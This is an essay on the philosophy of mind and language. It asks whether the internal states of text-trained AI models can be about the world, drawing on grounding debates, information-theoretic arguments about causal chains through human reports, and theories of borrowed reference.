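# Can AI models trained on human texts and images represent the world? Human-mediated causal and informational links as a basis for content

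## What would it mean for a model's internal state to be about the world?

Large language models learn to produce text mostly from text that people have written. When such a model processes a sentence about coconuts, it forms an internal pattern of numbers similar to those it forms for other sentences about coconuts. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree over what that pattern is about, if anything. It might be about the fruit, or only about the word "coconut" and the words that tend to appear near it. The model has never encountered a coconut, and any connection between its numbers and the fruit passes through what people have seen, believed and written. Models that learn from photographs and drawings raise a similar question, because people chose what to photograph and how to draw it.

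### How the models learn

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections with numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network does some task well. Language models are named for their training task, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The network receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next: P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. An algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the actual next token in the training text and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable in that context. Developers repeat this step across text that often contains trillions of words. To generate text, the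 trained model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each layer recomputes the vectors using the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". These intermediate vectors, called activations, are the internal states that the dispute is about. Words that occur in similar contexts get nearby vectors, which fits an old proposal in linguistics that one can infer a word's meaning from the words that appear around it.

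Vision-language models also turn pictures into vectors, in the same space as the text vectors. Developers commonly train them on captioned pictures, adjusting the weights until each picture's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions.

Next-token training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. They first show it examples of good answers to requests. Then they have people rank the model's responses, usually by how helpful, honest and harmless they are, and adjust the weights to make responses like the higher-ranked ones more likely.

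The fact that a base model learned only to predict text does not show that its states concern only text. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy, because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Natural selection, for example, selects only for reproductive success, yet it produced eyes. This is a good point, but it only removes an argument against world content and does not provide one in favour.

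### Maps, thermometers and mistakes

A representation, in the sense needed here, is a state that is about something and can be correct or incorrect. In a street map of Paris, the ink is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. The content is what the map is about and what it shows to be the case, for instance that a bridge crosses the Seine at a certain point. If that bridge has since collapsed, the map misrepresents Paris.

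A thermometer fits the same description. Its vehicle is the height of a column of liquid, and its content is the temperature of the air. A thermometer hung in direct sun may read 35 degrees when the air is at 25, and so misrepresent the air temperature. The liquid still accurately reflects the temperature of the glass bulb. The reading counts as an error only because the thermometer is supposed to measure the air.

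Most of the difficulty in a theory of content comes from explaining what a state is supposed to represent. Millière and Buckner use the stock example of a frog's neural state that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. If a state were simply about whatever causes it, the frog's state would be about flies-or-bees and would never be mistaken, so correlation alone can't account for error. Most philosophers who want an account of content in terms acceptable to natural science therefore appeal to function, meaning what the state is for, and try to explain that function by evolution or learning.

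The thermometer's function comes from its makers and users. *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon's introduction to a 2026 collection of papers on representation in brains and AI systems, defines derived content as content that depends on external interpreters and social conventions. The map's content is entirely derived, but part of what the thermometer does needs no interpreter. If everyone vanished, the liquid would still rise and fall with the temperature. It would still carry information about the temperature, because the height of the column would still change the probability of one temperature or another. But there would no longer be any reason to count the reading in the sun as a mistake about the air rather than a true record of the bulb.

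Underived content, which many writers call "intrinsic meaning", is content that a state has whether or not anyone interprets it. Human perceptions and beliefs are the usual examples. A belief that it is raining is about rain even if nobody interprets it that way. The dispute over language models concerns underived content, since everyone agrees that a user can read a model's output as being about coconuts.

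Researchers have a fair idea of how to look for misrepresentation inside a model. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that reads a sentence with a singular subject and wrongly continues it with a plural verb. A researcher trains a probe, a small model that predicts a property from another model's activations, to detect whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe detects "plural", the researcher can shift the activations towards "singular" and run the model again. If the model then produces the correct verb, there is decent though defeasible evidence that an internal state was wrong about the subject's number and that this error caused the wrong verb. A theory of content is still needed to establish that the state had the function of registering number in the first place.

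A state of that sort has text content, meaning it is only about a noun in a sentence. Few people find this very troubling. The hard question is whether any state of a language model can be wrong about coconuts in the way that this one is wrong about a noun.

### From symbols to vectors

Harnad (1990) raised this question in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* about the artificial intelligence of his day, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. The rules apply to the symbols' shapes, which are arbitrary, like the shape of the word "horse". A person can interpret the symbols as being about horses, but Harnad wrote that this interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like the meaning of the print in a book. He asked how a symbol's meaning could belong to the system itself.

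Harnad illustrates this with two versions of a task involving a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. In the milder version, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language from the dictionary alone. She looks up one unfamiliar string of characters, finds other unfamiliar strings, and looks those up in turn, without ever arriving at what anything means. This is very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar. On Harnad's view, they can do so because they already have a first language and know a good deal about the world. In the stronger version, the learner has to acquire Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary alone. Harnad thought that this was impossible, and that it was close to the position of a purely symbolic machine.

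Harnad also sketched a way for symbols to get their meaning from something other than more symbols. A system could start with sensory copies of the shapes that horses project onto the eye, learn which features distinguish horses from donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to the resulting category. It could then combine such names to describe other things. Harnad considered neural networks natural candidates for learning the features.

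Thirty years later, the neural networks existed, but their input was text rather than horses. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system that learns only from linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". In the story that is their best-known argument, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen what the messages describe, but it becomes excellent at spotting which signals follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer one of the islanders in the other's place.

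Bender and Koller make two separate claims about the octopus. The first is that it would be found out once an islander described, say, a coconut catapult and asked for advice on it. As a prediction about language models, this has held up poorly, since they often give plausible answers to such questions. The second is that the octopus's signals have meaning only in the mind of the islander who reads them. Good answers do not refute this claim, since the islander would supply the meaning however good the answers were. But the story supports the claim mostly by relying on the reader's agreement. Bender and Koller also take meaning to be a relation between expressions and a speaker's communicative intent. The octopus could lack intentions towards the islander, and hence lack meaning in their sense, even if some state inside it was about coconuts.

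In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell the octopus story so that nobody ever detects the octopus, which leaves only the claim about meaning to dispute. They then restate Harnad's problem for neural networks, asking how vectors, which a network transforms by algebra according to their numerical values alone, can refer to things in the world without relying on somebody else's interpretation. In a blog post marking the journal publication of the paper's final version in February 2026, they ask more simply whether any vector in a text-trained model is ever about dogs, uranium, elections or rainstorms.

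Unlike the shape of the word "coconut", the position of its vector is not arbitrary, because training put it near the vectors of words that people use in similar ways. But being near the vector for "palm" is a relation to another vector, and the relations between entries in a dictionary are not arbitrary either. In *Vector Grounding?*, a reply on his own website, Harnad (2023) pointed out that vector algebra is also symbol manipulation, and that one can carry out the recipe without understanding what any of the symbols mean. He had earlier placed his hopes in neural networks that learn from sensory contact with horses, so the network architecture was only part of his remedy.

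Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, rightly, that a model's output can't simply inherit its meaning from a human author, as a photocopy does. A photocopy of a letter means what the letter means because a person wrote the letter to convey something. Language models mostly produce sentences that no one has written before, so no particular author gives a new sentence its meaning. If it has one, something else must explain it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière look to the model's internal states. If those states have underived content and cause the output, the output can get its meaning from them.

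According to "Can AI models trained on human texts and images represent the world?", a state could be about coconuts even in a system that has no mind, understands nothing and is not conscious.

### Five things that people call grounding

Part of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use for at least five different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish them as follows.

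*Referential grounding* is whatever connects a representation, such as the word "Paris" or a map of Paris, to the thing in the world it is about. *Sensorimotor grounding* ties a concept to sensory and motor representations in the same system, so that the concept of football draws on what kicking a ball feels and looks like. *Relational grounding* ties words to other words, as when a child learns that bachelors are unmarried men. *Communicative grounding* is what two people in conversation do to make sure they mean the same thing. *Epistemic grounding* links language to a store of facts. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, did this when it looked up a patient's symptoms in a set of medical rules.

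They then settle on referential grounding by ruling out the other four kinds as explanations of how representations connect to the world. Relational grounding only connects one representation to another. In their view, so does sensorimotor grounding, because it connects the word "dog" to an inner image of a dog, and we still have to explain what makes the image about dogs. If the answer is that the image resembles dogs, then the resemblance explains the connection to the world, and the link between word and image does not. Communicative grounding presupposes what it would have to explain, since speakers can only calibrate words that already have some content. Epistemic grounding relies on a store of facts, whose entries need content of their own.

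Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved but agrees with the verdict in favour of referential grounding. Harnad agrees too, in a sense, since he has always taken the problem to be about connecting words to their referents.

He has some cause to complain about the treatment of sensorimotor grounding, however. His sensory copies of horses are tied to actual horses, which cause the copies through light and the eye, and which the system goes on to recognise and handle. Sensorimotor contact could therefore be what *supplies* referential grounding, and the elimination argument does not rule this out. The argument identifies what needs explaining but leaves open how much of the explanation has to involve senses and a body.

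Relational grounding may also matter more than the elimination suggests. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that a language model can distinguish Paris, France from Paris, Texas. The two names appear in different textual contexts, which is enough to tell them apart. This does not obviously determine which city each name refers to, and how far a rich enough web of relations could do so is disputed.

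### From the coconut to the activation

A concrete case helps to keep the candidates for content in view. A castaway sees a coconut on the north beach. She comes to believe that there are coconuts there, and she writes a sentence saying so. The sentence ends up in a training set, where software cuts it into tokens. Training on those tokens, and on a great many others, changes the model's weights. Later a user asks about food on the island, and an activation arises in the model as it prepares to answer. The chain runs:

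coconut → perception → belief → sentence → token → activation

The tokens of the user's current question and the weights, which carry traces of past sentences, both cause the activation at the end. If these causes trace back to coconuts at all, they do so through a human-mediated link, meaning a connection that runs through what people perceived, believed and wrote.

Any step may fail. The castaway may mistake a brown stone for a coconut. She may believe what a companion told her without looking for herself, or she may be lying or writing a novel. In each case, the model receives a string of tokens in the same format and has no independent access to the beach to check them.

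People also depend on long chains like this one. Hardly anyone encounters quarks or ancient cities directly, and Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that we learn about them from books, diagrams, instruments and what other people tell us. They admit that a model's *complete* dependence on such links differs substantially from the biological case.

Harnad considers this difference decisive. In 2023 he replied to a correspondent who had compared language models to blind people, who learn a great deal about colour from what the sighted tell them. Harnad agreed that words can be grounded through other words, and estimated that a person with around 1,000 directly grounded words could work out the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. But those first words have to be grounded in something other than words. A blind woman meets this condition because she has touched, heard and tasted much of what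 her vocabulary refers to, and she understands talk of colour in terms of that experience. A model trained only on text has no directly grounded words, so all of its grounding would have to be indirect.

How damaging this is depends on the question. Harnad asks what it would take for words to mean something *to* the model, and he admitted that he did not really know what "intrinsic meaning" was. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the more modest question of whether a state of the model is about anything. They think it can be, if the state carries information about a thing and training selected it for doing so. A thousand directly grounded words might be necessary for understanding but not for content. Harnad's reply does not show otherwise, and by his own account he had only skimmed the paper. Still, in light of his reply, anyone who says that other people's contact with coconuts works as well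 as one's own needs to explain how the content is transmitted.

The model in this story is simpler than those in use. The leading models of 2026 also take images, use tools such as search engines and programs that run code, and undergo reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using a score for the model's output or actions. Some of these additions may shorten the chain or bypass parts of it. The text-only model is useful as the limiting case because all its links to the world run through people. If those links are enough for world content, the additions are not needed for it; otherwise, the next question is which of the additions makes the difference.

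### Two hypotheses

According to the *world-content* hypothesis, some of the model's states are about coconuts, beaches and capital cities. According to the *text-content* hypothesis, they are about words and the statistics of words, and human readers supply the connection to the world. Neither hypothesis has to hold for the whole model. A state that registers whether a noun is plural has text content if it has any, but another state in the same model might be about fruit. Some philosophers reject both hypotheses. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, for example, argues that models lack the attitudes needed for their outputs to mean anything.

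When what people write about coconuts is true, a state that tracks their writing also tracks coconuts, so it is hard to tell whether the state is about the text or the world. The interesting cases are those where the text does not match the world. Suppose everyone on the islands writes that coconut milk cures fever, and it does not. A model trained on their letters forms a state that marks this sentence the same way it marks other things the islanders write down as fact. That state is mistaken if it is about coconut milk, but accurate if it is about what the islanders write. Similarly, if a blight kills every palm after training ends, a state about the palms becomes out of date, while a state about the letters remains correct.

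In both cases, the model behaves the same way under either hypothesis. The hypotheses differ over what counts as an error, and we can't determine that from the output alone.

In other cases, we might be able to observe a difference. Suppose the letters also contain, scattered over hundreds of pages, a record of who drank coconut milk and who recovered, and the record shows no benefit. The evidence in the text then contradicts the common saying. A state that tracks what coconut milk does should follow the record, even when the saying is repeated often, while a state that tracks only how often people say something should follow the saying. An experimenter could test this by training a model on a small dataset with the same kind of conflict.

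A result in favour of the record would count against a crude version of the text-content hypothesis, on which models follow the most frequent phrase. It would not rule out a subtler version, because the record is also text. A defender can reply that the state tracks a more complicated pattern in the text that happens to match the facts about fever. To answer that reply, we need a principled way to decide which link in the chain the final state represents when it correlates with several.

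## Does a state shaped by human reports carry information about the thing, or only about the report?

One way to decide is to say that the state is about whichever link in the chain it predicts best. Philosophers have worked on versions of this idea for more than forty years, mostly using examples involving dogs and retinas. For a text-trained model, it implies fairly clearly that the state is about the text. But the same reasoning would also imply that human perceptions are about retinas, so it is probably flawed.

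### Information along a chain

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised the best-known version, which he had published as a book two years earlier. He treated information as something objective, which exists whether or not anyone reads it. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, but P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the reading makes this certain. The connection also has to be lawful. If your telephone rings whenever a stranger across town dials a certain number, but only by coincidence, the ring carries no information about the stranger.

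According to Dretske's xerox principle, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. For example, if a sound carries the information that a doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button.

This would allow human-mediated links to carry information about the world. If the activation guaranteed the sentence, the sentence guaranteed the castaway's belief, and her belief guaranteed that there were coconuts on the beach, then the activation would carry the information that there were coconuts there, however many people stood in between.

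The castaway may lie or mistake a stone for a coconut, so her sentence leaves the probability of coconuts below 1. On Dretske's strict definition, it therefore doesn't carry the information that there are coconuts. He required a probability of 1 partly to protect the xerox principle, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. If 90% were enough, C could make B 91% probable and B could make A 91% probable, while C made A only 83% probable. Each link would meet the threshold, but the chain as a whole would not.

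Dretske also had an answer to the worry that nothing in real life has a probability of 1. When we read a voltmeter, we take for granted that its spring has not turned to putty. He called such background assumptions channel conditions and set the probability of their failing at zero. Perhaps we could treat the honesty and eyesight of writers in the same way for some facts. So many people have written independently that Paris is the capital of France that a shared error seems about as remote as the putty spring. The assumption is harder to justify for a single letter from the islands. Dretske held that you can't see that Jimmy has come home if it might be his twin brother Johnny, even when Johnny rarely comes home so early, and liars and careless observers are much more common than twins.

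Another of his examples is a greater problem for text-trained models. A gullible person believes whatever you tell him, including that there are three elephants in your backyard, so his beliefs have no reliable relation to the facts. He can still know about the elephants if he goes and looks, but a model that learns only from text cannot do this.

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a comment printed alongside Dretske's summary, argued that the strict definition leaves out most of what people call information. A lawyer's office staff may have information about where he is on holiday without knowing his exact location. A Geiger counter misses some particles and gives some false alarms, yet an experiment with one is still informative. On the xerox principle, Suppes thought that information decays along a chain, which is "exactly what we expect in the real world".

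Suppose a yes/no fact with even odds has to pass through the castaway's eyes, her judgement and her pen, each of which reverses the answer one time in ten. The answer is right 90% of the time after the first step, 82% after the second and 75.6% after the third. (Two reversals cancel out, which slows the decline a little.) Her sentence is worse evidence than what she saw, but it is still much better than a coin toss.

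Suppes seems right about this, and the rest of the argument needs his graded notion of information, on which a state carries information about a thing if it changes the probability of that thing, as the thermometer's reading does. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, also treats grounding as a matter of degree and credits language models with an "indirect causal grounding". One could measure how indirect it is by how much information about a thing reaches the model through human reports.

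The graded notion of information requires a range of possibilities. It is hard to say what information a state carries about whether coconuts are edible, because they always are. The usual solution is to compare many facts at once. If a model's state marks some statements one way and others another way, we can ask how much the mark changes the probability that a randomly chosen statement is true.

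### Why correlation favours the text

The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the average amount by which learning Y reduces our uncertainty about X. Learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y by the same average amount. Mutual information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning the answer to a yes/no question with even odds.

Let W be some fact about the world, T all the text that reaches the model in training and in use, and M the model's state. If the world affects the state only by way of the text, these form a chain, W → T → M. A standard theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives two limits:

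I(W;M) ≤ I(W;T)
I(W;M) ≤ I(T;M)

The first limit is that a state can't carry more information about coconuts than the text does, so no processing can recover something that nobody's writing reflects. The second limit is that a state can't carry more information about coconuts than it carries about the text.

The proof of the second limit is short and also shows how large the gap is. We can count what M tells us about W and T together in two ways, starting with either one:

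I(T;M) + I(W;M | T) = I(W;M) + I(T;M | W)

The bar means "given". Once the text is given, the world makes no further difference to the state, so the second term on the left is zero. That leaves:

I(T;M) = I(W;M) + I(T;M | W)

The final term is the information the state carries about the text beyond what the facts already settle, such as which words the writers chose and what they got wrong. It is never negative, so the state carries at most as much information about the world as about the text. The two amounts are equal when the facts account for all the information the state carries about the text.

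So if a state represents whatever it correlates with most strongly, it never represents the coconut in preference to the text. This holds for a model of any size, including one with a camera. The camera would give the model information about the world that doesn't pass through writers, but if we let T stand for text and camera signals together, the same inequality holds.

The same argument would show that people never see coconuts. When a person looks at a coconut, her brain state carries at least as much information about the pattern of stimulation on her retina as about the coconut. If strength of correlation fixed content, she would see only retinal patterns. Almost nobody accepts this, so strength of correlation does not fix content in people, and a weaker correlation with the world does not prove that a model's states are only about text. But a defender of world content cannot rely on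 correlation alone either. Showing that a model's state correlates with coconuts, even very well, is not enough, because the state correlates at least as well with writing about coconuts.

Dretske gave a further reason not to infer content from these quantities. Mutual information is an average, and content cannot be averaged. The number of bits measures how much information a state carries about a thing, but not what that information is. Two messages may contain the same number of bits when one reports that a grandmother has had a stroke and the other that a daughter is getting married.

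### Three reporters

The inequality compares the state with *all* the text that shapes it. A state can carry more information about the world than about any one sentence. The small example below shows this with calculated numbers, not measurements from a real model.

There is a 50% chance that a coconut is on the north beach, and each reporter is right about whether it is there 80% of the time. One imaginary state copies a single report. A second follows the majority of three independent reports. A third also follows the majority of three reports, but all three reporters copied the same source, which is right 80% of the time.

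| What the state does | Bits about the coconut | Bits about any one report used | Bits about all the reports used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies one report | 0.278 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the majority of three independent reports | 0.518 | 0.366 | 1 |
| Follows the majority of three copies of one source | 0.278 | 1 | 1 |

Copying one report gives a state that is right 80% of the time. The majority of three independent reports is right more often, because an error by one reporter no longer matters if the other two are right:

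0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

But the state matches any particular reporter only 84% of the time, since the other two can outvote him. It is better evidence about the beach than about what any one person said. With nine independent reporters, it would carry about 0.86 bits about the coconut.

This gain fits the intuition that a model trained on many people's writing can overcome the quirks of each writer. But the three reports together still determine the state completely, so the state carries a full bit about them, and the inequality holds. The three reports contain 0.594 bits about the coconut, and the majority state loses some of that because it doesn't record whether the vote was unanimous.

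A defender of world content might instead measure correlation by the share of uncertainty the state removes, but the result depends on how finely we describe the text. The majority state removes 52% of the uncertainty about the coconut and only 36% of the uncertainty about the exact pattern of three answers, which is about 2.76 bits. On that comparison, the state is more strongly correlated with the coconut. But if we describe the text only by whether at least two of the three reporters said yes, the state removes 100% of the uncertainty about it, so the correlation with the text is stronger.

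One could reply that "at least two of the three said yes" is an artificial thing for a state to be about, while "there is a coconut" is not. That is sensible, but it relies on how natural a content is, which correlations don't measure.

Roche and Sober discuss a parallel case from perception in *Disjunction and Distality*. Dogs produce different retinal patterns on different occasions, so a belief may make the presence of a dog more probable than it makes any single pattern. They answer that the belief may make it even more probable that *one or another* of those patterns occurred.

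The bottom row of the table matters most for real training data, because people often copy each other. Three islanders who repeat the same saying about coconut milk and fever provide no more evidence than one. To benefit from many reports, a model would have to treat repetition differently from independent agreement.

### Which cause does the state represent?

The distality problem is the difficulty of saying which link in a causal chain a state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a dog that causes a retinal projection, which causes a brain state. The problem is to explain why the state means *dog* rather than *retinal projection of a dog*. On the islands, the problem is to explain why an activation would mean *coconut* rather than *sentence about a coconut* or *belief about a coconut*.

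Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith each proposed a statistical solution on which, roughly, a state represents the thing that raises its probability by the largest factor. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object that on such theories a state represents causes that are too close to it. For example, if activity in a brain area depends strongly on faces, it will normally depend just as strongly on earlier activity in the visual system, so the theories would imply that it represents another part of the brain.

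Roche and Sober turn this objection into a proof. Let X be the coconut, C the sentence that it causes, and B the activation. Suppose that each cause raises the probability of its effects, and that the coconut makes no difference to the activation once we know whether the sentence occurred. Then

P(B | X) − P(B) = [P(B | C) − P(B)] × [P(C | X) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The last fraction is less than 1 as long as the coconut does not guarantee the sentence, so the coconut raises the probability of the activation by less than the sentence does. Suppose the coconut and the sentence each have a 50% probability, and the sentence is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the activation occurs 90% of the time with the sentence and 10% of the time without it. The sentence then raises the probability of the activation from 50% to 90%, while the coconut raises it only to 74%.

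Roche and Sober's main result covers a wide range of purely probabilistic theories, which determine a state's content from its causes and their probabilities alone. Their two tests require a theory to be able to identify the right link in a chain as the content, and to identify *dog* rather than *dog or distant fox*. The second test raises the same problem as the frog's flies and bees. The tests are easy, because a theory passes if it gives the right answer for even one set of probabilities. None of their basic theories passes both, and neither does any of the 240 combinations of them. A version that uses mutual information also fails.

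One of the theories passes the distality test. It says that a state represents whatever is most probable *given the state*, which can be a coconut rather than a sentence about one if coconuts are common enough and sentences about them are rare enough. But it is strange for the state to represent the coconut because coconuts are common, rather than because of any special connection between the two. The theory also fails the other test, since *dog or distant fox* is always at least as probable as *dog*.

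This does not show that every purely probabilistic theory must fail. Roche and Sober found one that passes both tests by comparing the squares of probabilities. They admit the measure looks odd, and it fails a slightly harder test about foxes, but they see it as a reason to keep looking for a purely probabilistic theory. Artiga and Sebastián are less hopeful and suggest adding functions to the account, which seems the better option on present evidence.

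Jerry Fodor tried a different approach, called asymmetric dependence. Foxes sometimes cause the state that means *dog*, but only because dogs cause it. If dogs did not cause it, foxes would not either, but dogs could still cause it if foxes did not. On Fodor's theory, the state represents the cause that the other causes depend on in this one-sided way.

The theory gives the right answer about foxes, but according to the Stanford entry, it gives the wrong one about links in a causal chain. Suppose that dogs cause the state by way of a single retinal projection. If dogs looked different, they would no longer cause the state, though the projection still would. If the projection no longer caused the state, dogs wouldn't either. The dogs' influence depends on the projection's and not the other way round, so the theory implies that the state represents the projection.

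Fodor's conditions also rule out coconuts as the content of the state. If people began to call coconuts by another name, coconuts would stop causing the activation, but the old word would still cause it. If the word stopped causing the activation, coconuts would stop causing it too. However, a model usually has many routes to the same activation, including descriptions that never use the word. If any one route fails, the others still work, so there is no single cause on which all the others depend, and by Fodor's conditions the state then has no content at all.

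The word "coconut" affects the model only because people once saw coconuts and wrote about them, so its influence depends historically on the fruit. But Fodor required the dependence to hold in the present, and with good reason. A bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate only because food did so earlier, yet salivation does not mean *food*. Anyone who wants history to count needs a different theory, on which the right sort of past gives a state its content.

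Dretske's work suggests another way to explain how a state can be about something more distant than its nearest cause. Very different sensory inputs can lead to the same belief, even when they have no physical property in common. All they share, he wrote, is the information they carry. A person may learn that her fuel tank is nearly empty from a needle, a warning light or a passenger, and it is natural to say that her belief is about the fuel rather than any of these sources.

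Something similar could happen in a language model. A recipe, a shipping record and a letter in French may all produce the same activation although they have hardly a word in common, which makes it hard to say that the activation is about a particular form of words. These texts are all about coconuts, but they also all come from people who had coconuts in mind. When a castaway sees, touches and tastes a coconut, the routes to his mental state, traced back, meet only at the fruit. The routes to the model's state meet before that, at what people believe. If everyone shares a false belief about coconut milk, all of the model's routes carry the mistake. Having many routes therefore suggests that the state is not just about words, but does not by itself show that it is about coconuts rather than people's beliefs about them.

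On Karen Neander's causal account, a perceptual state represents what it has the function of being caused by. A toad's brain responds to prey *by* responding to a pattern of light, not the other way around, which is a reason to think its state represents the prey rather than the light. Likewise, if a model's state responds to coconuts at all, it does so by responding to text.

The account still needs a way to determine which link in the causal chain the state represents. The state also responds to the castaway's belief by responding to her text, and to the storm that brought down the coconuts by responding to the coconuts. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that this distality problem remains even for Neander's theory, which he considers perhaps the most sophisticated of its kind. His own version relies on perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of an object's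 size or colour while the light reaching the eye changes. Philosophers still dispute whether this works for vision.

A model could have a rough textual counterpart to constancy if its state stayed the same while the reports changed for reasons that had nothing to do with the beach. If one of the three reporters is right only 20% of the time, a state that follows the plain majority carries 0.124 bits about the coconut. A state that reverses that reporter's answer before counting the votes carries 0.518 bits, as much as the majority state did when all three were fairly reliable. We would expect a system that tracks the beach to correct for a bad reporter, and an experimenter could look for this. But the correction still works only on text. To say that its purpose is to get the coconuts right, we would have to show that training gave the state that function.

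### Writing about what is not there

The reports so far have at least been attempts to describe the beach, but much of what people write is not like that. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers whether a model's states correlate with words, which correlate with the things they refer to. He calls it "a significant hurdle" that words are often radically decoupled from those things. People write about what is absent, past, future, possible, false, abstract or fictional. This is a serious objection, though Williams raises it only in a footnote and does not try to settle it.

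The word "coconut" does not reliably indicate that a coconut is near the writer. A novelist in a city flat can fill a chapter with coconuts, while islanders who live among them may have no reason to mention them. If a state had to correlate with the presence of coconuts near the writer to carry information about them, few texts would help. The objection that the state carries information only about the report is strongest against accounts that require this correlation.

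A text can carry information about something distant in space or time. A letter that says there were coconuts on the north beach last March is evidence about that beach last March, wherever the writer is now. Absence and the past therefore pose little problem once we ask about facts rather than nearby objects. A text can also carry information about the future. Dretske points out that a barometer carries information about coming weather because it depends on present conditions that also affect the weather, and a well-informed forecast can do the same. Abstract things are harder to account for, since the number seven does not cause anybody to write about it. However, the Stanford entry lists this as an objection to causal theories of *human* thought, so the problem is not specific to language models.

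Falsehood and fiction do reduce the information. Suppose that half of the sentences about coconuts on the beach come from novels, where they match the facts only by chance, and that the other half are right 80% of the time. A sentence picked at random is then right 65% of the time, and a state that copies it carries 0.066 bits about the coconut, down from 0.278 without the novels. If the state also registers which sentences come from novels, the figure rises to 0.139. Novels usually look different from shipping records, so a model could well learn to tell them apart.

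Weak reports can also be reliable when combined. If 101 independent reports are each right 65% of the time, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time. So decoupling need not break the connection with the world, but it does make the connection depend on two conditions that may not hold. The errors have to be fairly independent, and the text has to contain some sign of which sentences are meant to be true. Where a false belief is universal, neither condition holds, and more text only repeats the error.

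### What writers leave unsaid

People also choose what to mention. Hardly anyone writes that a coconut is bigger than a grape, so how often a sentence appears is a poor guide to how often it is true. Omissions can still be informative if writers leave things out for good reasons.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) used this idea in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so "Ann ate two coconuts" entails "Ann ate a coconut". A cooperative writer who has just written the first sentence has no reason to add the second, because it would tell the reader nothing new. Adding it would be as pointless as writing "Ann ate a coconut" twice in a row.

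They turned this into a test on probabilities. Assume that writers balance how informative a sentence is against the effort of writing it. Then x entails y exactly when

P(x, then y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then stop)

The left side gives the odds that a writer who has written x goes on to write y instead of stopping, and the right side gives the same odds after the writer has written y. If the two are equal, y is as redundant after x as it is after y. A model that has learned the probabilities of such text perfectly would therefore contain enough information to work out which sentences entail which. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also recovered entailments from a model they had trained on artificial text by writers of this kind.

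This helps with the decoupling objection. Novelists have as little reason as anyone else to write that Ann ate two coconuts and then that she ate a coconut, since the first claim entails the second. Fiction and falsehood can therefore provide evidence about entailment even when they provide none about what happened on the beach.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu et al., 2024) tried a similar test on ordinary language models. The test distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance across many datasets and models, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. Entailed sentences tended to be relatively likely continuations. The probable reason is that people deliberately repeat themselves more often than the theory assumes, for instance when they explain or sum up what they just said.

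The later result supports the claim that models' predictions reflect something about what sentences mean, but it counts against the original explanation of how they do so. Even the ideal result would not solve the distality problem, because entailment is a relation between sentences. Someone can know that "Ann ate two coconuts" entails "Ann ate a coconut" without knowing what a coconut is.

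## Can reference be passed from human speakers to a model?

A person who does not know what a coconut is can still talk about coconuts. If she finds the word on a shopping list and asks a shopkeeper whether he has any, her question is about coconuts, even though she could not pick one out on the shelf. Many philosophers explain this by saying that she borrows the word's reference, its connection to the fruit, from people who know more. If a language model can do the same, its words could refer to coconuts even though its internal states correlate more closely with text than with the fruit.

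### How people borrow reference

Saul Kripke gave the best-known account of borrowed reference in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures published as a book in 1980. On his account, parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. In Kripke's example, someone who hears about the physicist Richard Feynman in a marketplace can then refer to Feynman, even if he forgets who mentioned the name and could not tell Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. It is enough that the name reached him through a chain of speakers that goes back to Feynman.

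Kripke was arguing against the view that a name refers to whoever best fits the description a speaker associates with it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a case against this view. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. If Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. On the description view, he would be saying something true about Gödel, because Gödel best fits what Luke believes about "Peano".

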